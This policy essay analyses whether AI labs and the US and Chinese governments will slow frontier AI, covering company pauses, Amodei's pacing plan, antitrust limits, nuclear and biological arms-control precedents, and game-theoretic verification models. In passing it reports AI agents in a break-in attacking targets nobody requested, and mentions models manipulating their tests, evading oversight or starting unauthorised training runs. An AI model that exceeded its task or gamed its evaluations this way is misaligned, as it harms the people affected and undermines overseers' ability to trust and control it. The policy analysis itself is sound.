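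Neither company can have fallen far behind the other in August, since their halts came so close together. OpenAI's first halt also failed to solve its problem, as another of its models got online about a month after the company announced that halt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan early in September that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies deciding case by case.

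OpenAI had made a more predictable promise. Its safety policy commits it to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it can build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face break-in may have reached that level, but as of late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. The company said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Because OpenAI decides for itself whether its threshold applies, it can avoid pausing without breaking its unilateral promise. Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous test results suggests that this can happen even when a company is honest.

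These halts count against the crudest version of the argument, that a company never stops for anything. They are only weak evidence against the more careful version, that a company will not give up an advantage that matters, because a company can halt without agreeing to do less than its competitors, as an airline does when it grounds its planes after a crash.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei proposed slowing down without waiting for another accident. His reasons included the faster progress he had seen since the summer and the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought other companies should act as if the break-in had happened to them.

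He also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Current models show much more about what can go wrong. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

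His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei said some of this would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

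ABC News describes several levels of agreement within the international step. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder agreement would require tests before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei compared this with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

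Anthropic's immediate commitment was therefore a transparency measure, and everything in the plan that would limit speed depended on other companies or on governments.

Rivals endorsed Anthropic's call for a slowdown within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centre capacity, so his company earns money from the growth of a competitor. Neither man announced a limit on his own company's progress in these replies.

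### David Sacks's reply

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted AI kept in check by product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, rather than by government approvals. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, presents the reply as proof that the companies were bluffing.

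Sacks was right that no company needs permission to train fewer models or train them later. Altman conceded this when he said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. This weakens the position of anyone who says disaster may be months away but waits for Congress to act.

But Sacks did not address the reason the companies gave for waiting. A developer that slows down alone may fall behind while the danger from other developers continues, which is why Anthropic dropped its promise in February. Sacks's advice works best for a company with a large lead, or one that expects others to follow its example.

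Liability would at least make carelessness more expensive for all American companies, without requiring them to agree on a pace of development. But courts award damages after the harm is done, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Amodei later argued for keeping liability and adding regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone is not enough.

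### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected this defence. AI companies that agreed to delay their best models for safety might have to make a similar argument.

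An article in Lawfare says that real and perceived legal uncertainty already discourages labs from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It calls for clearer protection from policymakers. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Earlier in September, Anthropic had asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

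Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption is compatible with all this, because a company can invite evaluators, publish its safety tests or stop a training run without making an agreement with a competitor. Common safety standards are probably less legally risky than an agreement on speed, although their details would matter. A deal in which rivals promise each other to improve their models more slowly would help most with the race, but it also carries the greatest legal risk.

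On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), legislators urged the labs to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. They meant this as a stopgap because AI was moving faster than governments could. But a letter from state legislators does not protect companies from federal antitrust law, so a cautious company lawyer would still want some assurance from the federal government first.

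Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private agreement, but it doesn't explain why a company declines to slow down on its own. It would matter much less if Congress imposed the same limit on every company, as Amodei now wants.

### Anthropic's measures in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had done some of this without waiting for others. It had delayed its next pretraining run from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. Constantin reports that some launches slipped as a result. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, to alignment, security and safeguards, and dozens had already moved.

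These were unilateral acts. Amodei said he would extend the training delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January. The staff transfers may matter as much as the delay, because people who work on safeguards have less time to make the next model more capable.

Anthropic's delays are short compared with what Amodei has said would help. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that he recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. In September he had hoped to gain a year or two, and Anthropic would need nearly nine six-week delays to gain one year.

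Lotz reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. That is fair, since six weeks would be almost half of a three-month gap between Anthropic and its nearest rival. But delaying a training run by six weeks sets a company back by less than six weeks overall, because it can keep improving its existing models and may use the chips for something else in the meantime.

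In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full stop. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This would be a sort of unconditional promise, but Anthropic alone would judge when to keep it.

### What the companies gave up

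By early December, no company had clearly lost its competitive position because of these acts. In mid-September, after Anthropic's summer halt, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as the company winning the race. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic also completed a record-breaking stock market debut that month. On the day Amodei announced the training delay, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, to well above their initial price. Many things move a share price, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

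OpenAI made a different kind of concession in September, when it said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. This may have cost its owners money or delayed their gains. But a company can put off selling shares without slowing its research, and OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decision. Amodei's claim is hard to check because nobody knows how large Anthropic's lead would have been otherwise.

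Not all other companies followed Anthropic in delaying. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Google DeepMind broke no promise, because there was no agreement on self-improvement. Had Anthropic's delay been part of one, Google DeepMind would have appeared to be taking advantage of it. The episode shows why a company might hesitate to extend such a delay.

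The evidence so far fits a version of the argument in which companies will accept weeks of delay for safety but will not let competitors overtake them. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can hold back before progress plateaus, without an accident and without a guarantee from anyone else. The argument's bluntest supporters would have predicted less restraint. A company with a comfortable lead might hold back much more, but only as far as it could without losing that lead.

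### Why the companies called for a slowdown

Some critics attribute the statements to self-interest. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making the case to stop open-source AI and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar charge, that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition. Karpf observed that when Anthropic called for a slowdown, it was preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. But he mainly doubts that the industry should police itself, even if its leaders are sincere.

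A desire for regulatory advantage does not easily explain why Anthropic would delay its own model before any rule required its rivals to do the same. Nor does it easily explain the signatures from staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta, who had little reason to help Anthropic stay ahead. It would explain much better why the leading company wants rules for everyone, since a slowdown that froze the rankings would benefit whoever was on top, and small companies might struggle to pay for testing.

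Publicity better explains the general warnings. A company that describes its product as almost too powerful to control is also advertising it, and the June report drew accusations of hype for this reason. But publicity does not explain why 267 people signed the July statement anonymously. Anthropic also did not announce its training delay before its stock market debut, when a display of caution might have won it the most attention. It may have feared that investors would dislike the news, so the timing is only weak evidence of sincerity.

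Robert O'Callahan, a Google software engineer who signed the statement, says he did so simply because he agreed with it. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), he vouches for the sincerity of the other signatories he knows. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because they would be disturbed to find none. He is not a neutral witness, but some of the signatories work on safety for a living, and it would be strange if none of them were worried.

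A company can also have both sincere and self-interested reasons for restraint. Amodei says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. If he is right, caution helps a company attract some of the talent it needs to compete, so restraint is less of a disadvantage than the simple game assumes. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, replies that a company could set the same example from second place, and that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too.

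For the argument about racing, a company's motive for holding back matters less than whether it continues to do so when that puts it at a disadvantage. The delay Amodei announced in November could test this better than any of the statements. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its safeguards in January, but a rival has just released a stronger model, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep waiting.

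## Whether governments would slow their own AI industries

A government could hold back every AI company in its country at once, which would remove the fear of domestic rivals that keeps companies from stopping alone. But it would still have to worry about other governments. If the argument about racing is right, no state will limit a technology that is still improving and might decide its contest with a rival. Past cases in which some states and one group of scientists held back are a rough test of that prediction.

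### Four earlier cases of restraint

| Case | Was the technology still advancing? | What the restraining side gave up | Did rivals follow? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Nixon renounces biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | Weapons of doubtful military use | The Soviet Union promised to, then cheated | No |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Yes, quickly | Almost three years of tests | Yes, until the Soviet Union resumed | Partly |
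| US test moratorium of 1992 and the 1996 test ban | Slowly | Further tests, after more than 1,000 | Yes, but France and China tested more first | Mostly |
| Scientists' pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes, it had barely begun | About seven months of certain experiments | Apparently | No, but no state was involved |

By 1969 the United States had a plant in Arkansas for producing biological weapons, and trials at sea had shown that germs released into the wind could infect animals over very large areas. Nixon gave the weapons up anyway and asked nothing of the Soviet Union in return. He wasn't giving up much, because government reviewers thought the weapons slow and unpredictable, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Poorer countries might also have learned from a continuing American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

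In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections, and then greatly expanded its own programme in secret. Ken Alibek, who helped run that programme before he emigrated in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. The United States did hold back before the technology reached a plateau, but the Soviet Union took advantage of this and was not reassured by restraint it could not see.

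Nuclear tests were far more valuable in 1958, when both superpowers were shrinking hydrogen bombs to fit on missiles and learning from each series of tests. But public alarm about radioactive fallout was growing. In March the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing. It had just finished a large series, and the United States was about to begin one. The United States and Britain offered to stop when talks on a test ban opened at the end of October. After two last Soviet tests in early November, all three countries stopped testing for 34 months without a treaty or inspectors, although France tested its first bomb in 1960.

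The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961 with almost no warning. It exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever tested, and it must have been preparing for some time. This is a strong precedent for the fear that China would exploit an AI pause. Yet the moratorium began while the technology was advancing quickly, and it lasted nearly three years. The treaty that followed in 1963 was less of a sacrifice. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which dealt with most of the fallout, but both superpowers went on improving their warheads through underground tests.

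The test ban of the 1990s fits the claim much better. The Cold War was over, American warhead designs were mature, and computer simulations could provide some of what tests had. The Soviet Union had announced a moratorium in 1991. Congress imposed a nine-month halt in 1992 against President Bush's wishes, and President Clinton extended it, even after China tested a bomb in October 1993. China, which carried out only about 45 tests in all, did not stop until July 1996. France ran a last series in 1995 and 1996. Both then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

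Recombinant DNA is the opposite case. In July 1974, soon after scientists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more hazardous experiments. The delay was short and covered few experiments, and there was not yet a biotechnology industry with investors to satisfy. Governments also paid for most of the research and could insist on the rules. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up the secret organisation that would apply genetic engineering to germ weapons.

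The claim that states never restrain themselves before a plateau is therefore false. But people remember these cases because restraint happened, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens. In October 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientific advisers under Robert Oppenheimer urged the United States not to develop the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. His decision and Nixon's suggest a narrower claim, that states rarely give up a technology they expect to be decisive unless they have a substitute for it. How much leaders expect to gain from a technology matters more than whether progress has flattened.

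### What American officials say

President Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, wins!" on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for pacing. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he added in the same post that the only guardrail the country needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was on stage, and told the audience that "whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress".

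In a May 2025 interview, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked Vice President Vance whether the government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too. In context, his warning about China is more hesitant than it sounds when quoted alone. He was reasoning like someone in a trust dilemma, and he left open what he would do if he were sure China would pause. Trump's statements leave much less room for a pause, since a president who thinks the winner takes everything would want to race even if China had stopped.

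The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, wants to discuss the risks of AI while keeping America ahead of China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he sees an American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, slowing American companies would create a safety risk.

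The administration has nevertheless been willing to hold back leading American AI products when it saw a security reason. Its export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and it forced a delay in the release of GPT-5.6. But both measures only held up releases, so they are poor evidence that Washington would accept slower development.

### What Chinese officials say

China's government also rejects a slowdown, though it is much more willing to talk about rules. On the day of Trump's post, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global AI governance. Forlini reports that many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead, like the limits on chip exports. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, pointed out that Amodei's essay came just as the gap between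 Chinese and American models was shrinking. Amodei probably reinforced this suspicion by asking for a speed limit while repeating that the United States should not sell China advanced chips.

President Xi has spoken in favour of safety more consistently than Trump. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he called for shared rules and technical standards. In November he said China and the United States should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). These statements do not commit China to slower development. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power.

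China regulates AI at home more heavily than the United States does. It requires companies to register and test many of their models, and it has strict rules for companion chatbots. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, says these rules haven't dramatically slowed innovation. That makes Chinese regulation good evidence against the claim that any safety rule loses the race, but it doesn't show a state accepting a slower pace.

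Some Chinese scholars go further than their government. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who has chaired an expert committee on AI governance for the Chinese government, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. The article said governments must be prepared to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems if worrying abilities appeared. Xue's co-authors included prominent Western researchers, so experts in both countries can evidently agree on such a text, though neither government has adopted it.

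### What Trump and Xi agreed in September and November

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump said that morning he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted them.

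The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which differ slightly. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". The Chinese text used the ordinary name and said "in November". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials had held the first dialogue during trade talks shortly before the summit.

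The incident channel resembles Cold War hotlines, but Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Almost two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

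Some people in China wanted the November talks to settle these details. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, suggested in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue in November will discuss") that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk, and then on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. A reporting duty with a penalty would have gone well beyond what the leaders had announced.

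On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

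After the leaders met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be allowed to act on its own in major military operations. This goes somewhat further than a 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, the new agreement has no published text, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention it. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the same gathering he opposed global rules that might stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned no specific safety mechanism.

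It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue in November. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next round for that month. The governments may have counted the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

In two months, the two governments have gone from having no regular talks on AI to having some, and each has said publicly that AI needs human control. This is real progress, but neither has accepted a limit on development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad.

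### How a freeze looks from ahead and from behind

A freeze keeps everyone where they are, so it usually suits the leader better than the country in second place. In 1958, President Eisenhower's science advisers told him that a nuclear test ban would preserve a technical advantage that the United States would otherwise lose within a few years. China was behind in the 1990s, which helps to explain why it finished its tests before it signed a ban.

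Each side's interest in a freeze depends as much on what it expects to happen next as on its present position. A follower that expects to overtake the leader has a lot to lose from a freeze. But if it expects the leader's AI to start improving itself and pull far ahead, a freeze would protect it from a much worse defeat. A leader should want a freeze if its advantage is shrinking, but not if it is growing.

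On this reasoning, an agreement is less likely when each government is optimistic about its own side's chances, because neither then sees much reason to stop racing. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". If Chinese leaders believed this and thought chips would decide the race, they might be eager to stop it. Babic thinks American companies are clinging to a vanishing lead, and American leaders might also be eager to stop if they believed that.

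The form of the limit also changes who benefits. Suppose, on an invented scale, the United States is at 100, China is at 90, and both gain 20 points a year, so China is six months behind.

| Limit | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| Immediate freeze | China stays 10 points behind for as long as the freeze lasts |
| Both slow to 5 points a year | The gap stays at 10 points, but China now needs two years to close it |
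| Both stop at 120 | The United States arrives after a year and waits; China draws level six months later |

A speed limit applied equally to both countries would quadruple the American lead in time, while a ceiling on capability would remove it by letting China catch up. China might therefore accept a ceiling and refuse a speed limit, but an American government that insists on staying ahead would prefer the speed limit. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts that the follower would be tempted to break a pause. A ceiling would weaken that temptation because the follower could catch up without cheating. However, it would be hard to set, since both governments would have to agree on how to measure capability and what level is still safe.

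### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that any binding deal is possible now and proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. Talks would help both countries do this better by letting them share warnings about new threats and methods of testing whether a model can, for instance, design a novel pathogen or evade human control.

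Some of this knowledge would also help a rival build better AI. Sheehan would accept sharing it if it improved safety far more than capability. For example, he thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Where sharing a technique is too risky, the two sides could instead discuss their general approach to testing.

The talks would also give each government a better idea of how seriously the other takes the danger. Officials can't just trust the other side's claim that it is testing for some risk, but Sheehan says they can often tell from a long conversation whether the other side has thought about it. Without any information, leaders in both countries will tend to assume that their rival is ignoring safety altogether.

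The plan's great merit is that two governments can carry it out even if they reject limits. Bessent described something quite close to it in November. But a country acting only for itself will do too little. If an escaped AI system would harm both countries, each bears all the losses from its own delay and receives only part of the benefit. Better tests do not change this, because a government that learned its next model was dangerous might still release it for fear that its rival would release one first. Sheehan says his approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly. If automated research is speeding up AI development as much as Amodei believes, they may not have time.

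### Using the threat of restrictions

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently behind. They say the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", or restrictions on trade, to get a deal that binds both sides. Chips are the obvious thing to restrict, because China still buys or rents some of the best ones from abroad.

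The small game from earlier shows how such a threat could work. Joint restraint was worth 4 points to each side in that game, but it might be worth only 2 to a country frozen in second place, while racing alone and overtaking the leader might be worth 3. With those values, China would refuse to hold back even if inspectors could prove that the Americans had stopped. It would hold back if threatened restrictions cut the value of racing alone to 1, or if a better offer, such as a ceiling that let China catch up, raised the value of joint restraint above 3.

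A threat to withhold chips works only if agreeing would end the restrictions. The United States has already imposed many restrictions and tightened them again in November, and its officials say they intend to stay ahead. China could reasonably conclude that it will be short of chips whether it signs or not. So far it has responded by building its own. AsiaOne quotes Bessent on the "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence. Each year that this continues weakens the threat, but if Bessent is right about how far behind Chinese chips are, the threat will keep some force for a good while.

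China can also retaliate, since American industry depends on Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Sheehan objects to any bargaining over safety. He argues that AI safety needs sustained effort from people who care about it, and that a country making a half-hearted concession in return for chips won't provide that. His argument is persuasive about the quality of safety research, but less so about a cap on the size of training runs, which a reluctant country could still obey.

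### A pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues that the two countries need to agree on very little. She expects their differences over surveillance, censorship and military AI to remain, but says neither country gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself or evade oversight. She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and that specified kinds of development slow or stop when those signs appear, rather than negotiate a permanent limit on the pace of development.

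Her suggested signs include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual increases in the use of computing power;
- methods of development that leave people less able to see what AI systems are doing.

Mechanisms for slowing AI development must work before a model has a dangerous ability, because it may be too late afterwards. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each side finds it wiser to comply.

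A pact that requires a slowdown only once a threshold is met has an advantage over a freeze, because neither government has to admit today that its companies should slow down. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can sign in the belief that the slowdown will never happen, but it will resist when the slowdown is about to begin. Anthropic already says it has met its own threshold of this kind, so a pact that used Wagman's first sign as its threshold might require a slowdown almost at once, which neither Trump nor Xi wants. If the negotiators set the threshold high enough to avoid this, the slowdown could come too late.

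Punishing cheating is also difficult. The Financial Action Task Force, where Wagman used to chair a risk group, sets international rules against money laundering and can publicly list countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere then become warier of doing business in those countries. This works well against small countries that need access to the world's banks. No group of countries has that kind of power over both the United States and China, so each would have to punish the other itself, most likely by resuming the race.

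A government would have to detect a breach before it could punish one, and most of Wagman's signs appear inside a company. A rival could not tell from outside that a model had started to manipulate its tests, or that AI agents now did most of a laboratory's research. Each government would need to know a good deal about the work inside the other's laboratories to tell whether it was time to slow down.

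## How seeing a rival's work could calm a race or worsen it

A government could learn something about a rival's laboratories by spying, but far more if the rival agreed to be open. People who want AI developers to open up their work say that transparency can replace limits on development, that it has to come before limits, or that it enforces limits once rivals have agreed to them. These three claims call for different kinds of openness, and evidence for one may not support the others.

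### Three claims for transparency

Transparency could replace limits if it made developers more careful without anyone promising to slow down, and it might do this by correcting exaggerated fears. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, blame the mistaken belief for a dangerous American build-up and suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the Americans kept building after 1961 and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so exaggerated fear cannot have been the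 only cause.

Openness can also expose reckless practice. A developer that skimps on containment saves time while everyone shares the risk, and this is easier when nobody is watching. If outsiders could see it, customers might leave and regulators might step in. But exposure could also worsen the race, since one visibly careless competitor would release Anthropic from its promise to match careful ones.

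Openness might also remove the advantage of secret advances, because a developer that had to share each new method within weeks would gain little by rushing to find one. In the earlier game, this would lower T, the payoff for racing alone, much as a plateau would. But sharing methods would also help whoever was behind to catch up.

The argument for why transparency must come before limits is that two governments can hardly negotiate a maximum size for training runs if neither knows how large the other's runs are now. Each will also want to know that it could detect a breach before it signs. In *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a nuclear test ban, some of which later became part of the treaty. He thinks AI needs similar joint trials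 but cannot wait two decades for them.

Daley also considers a bargain in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance, let the other side monitor them, and remain free to carry them out. Each would give up some secrecy in exchange for some warning of the other's runs. This would be easier to agree on than a cap on capability. But a leader who expected even a small lead to become permanent would have no reason to accept, because the warning would help the other side respond.

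Rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without first agreeing on transparency. Three nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty or inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the naval powers limited their largest warships between the world wars because spies could check on shipbuilding well enough. A state has to be able to see whether its rival is complying, but it doesn't always need the rival's help. It would need much more help with AI, since a training run is far easier to hide than a battleship.

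### How likely detection must be

The claim that transparency enforces limits is the easiest to put into numbers. In the earlier game, each side got 4 points if both held back and 2 if both raced. Let T be the points a side gets for racing while the other holds back. When T is 5, each side does better by breaking an agreement, even if it is certain the other is keeping it.

Suppose now that inspectors detect cheating with probability d, and that the other side then races too. The cheat gets 5 if it escapes detection and 2 if it does not, so on average cheating is worth:

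5(1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d

Keeping the agreement is worth 4 to each side, and cheating is worth 5 − 3d on average, where d is the chance that inspectors detect it. Each side therefore does at least as well by keeping the agreement when 4 ≥ 5 − 3d, or d ≥ 1/3, so inspectors could miss two out of three violations and still deter cheating.

Inspectors need to be more reliable when the prize is larger. The general condition is d ≥ (T − 4)/(T − 2), so d must be at least 75% when T is 10 and 89% when T is 20. A government that thinks superintelligence would let its owner rule the world will want near certainty.

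The example assumes that the honest side would respond by racing. This is plausible, since racing gives it 2 and continuing to hold back alone gives it 0. Some wartime evidence also supports the assumption. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

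It also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If there is a 10% chance that a mistake will set off a race when both sides are honest, joint restraint is worth only 3.8, and the required chance of detection rises from 33% to 40%. Accidents can do the same damage. Germany and Britain refrained from bombing cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed. An AI agent that started an unauthorised training run could end an agreement in much the same way.

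Above all, the example assumes that inspectors catch cheating in time. If a cheat has already gained half of its extra 3 points when inspectors discover it, the chance of detection must be at least 67% to deter it. If it has gained more than two-thirds of them, even certain detection will not deter it.

### How quickly rivals must find out

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study this timing problem in a model of two competing firms. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to some maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm sees its rival's models only after a lag, when the rival releases them.

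Suppose both firms have agreed to keep pace with safety research, which limits them to half their maximum speed, and each sees the other's work after a six-month lag. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of development at full speed. Its rival then starts racing too but cannot go any faster than the first firm, so the lead lasts.

Whether the firms can keep to a safe pace in this model depends on the danger as well as the lag. If the danger is small compared with the profits from racing, they race even when the lag is very short. If the danger is great enough, they can sustain a safe pace however long the lag is. Between these extremes, they can do so only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking a company's unreleased models.

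However, a race between the two firms remains stable no matter how long each takes to see the other's models. If each expects the other to race, seeing those models sooner only confirms the expectation. Monitoring can make restraint possible, but someone still has to get both firms to start holding back.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which a firm that stops cannot start again and its rival finds out only after a delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped loses ground, and the danger keeps growing because its rival is still racing. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither gains by stopping first.

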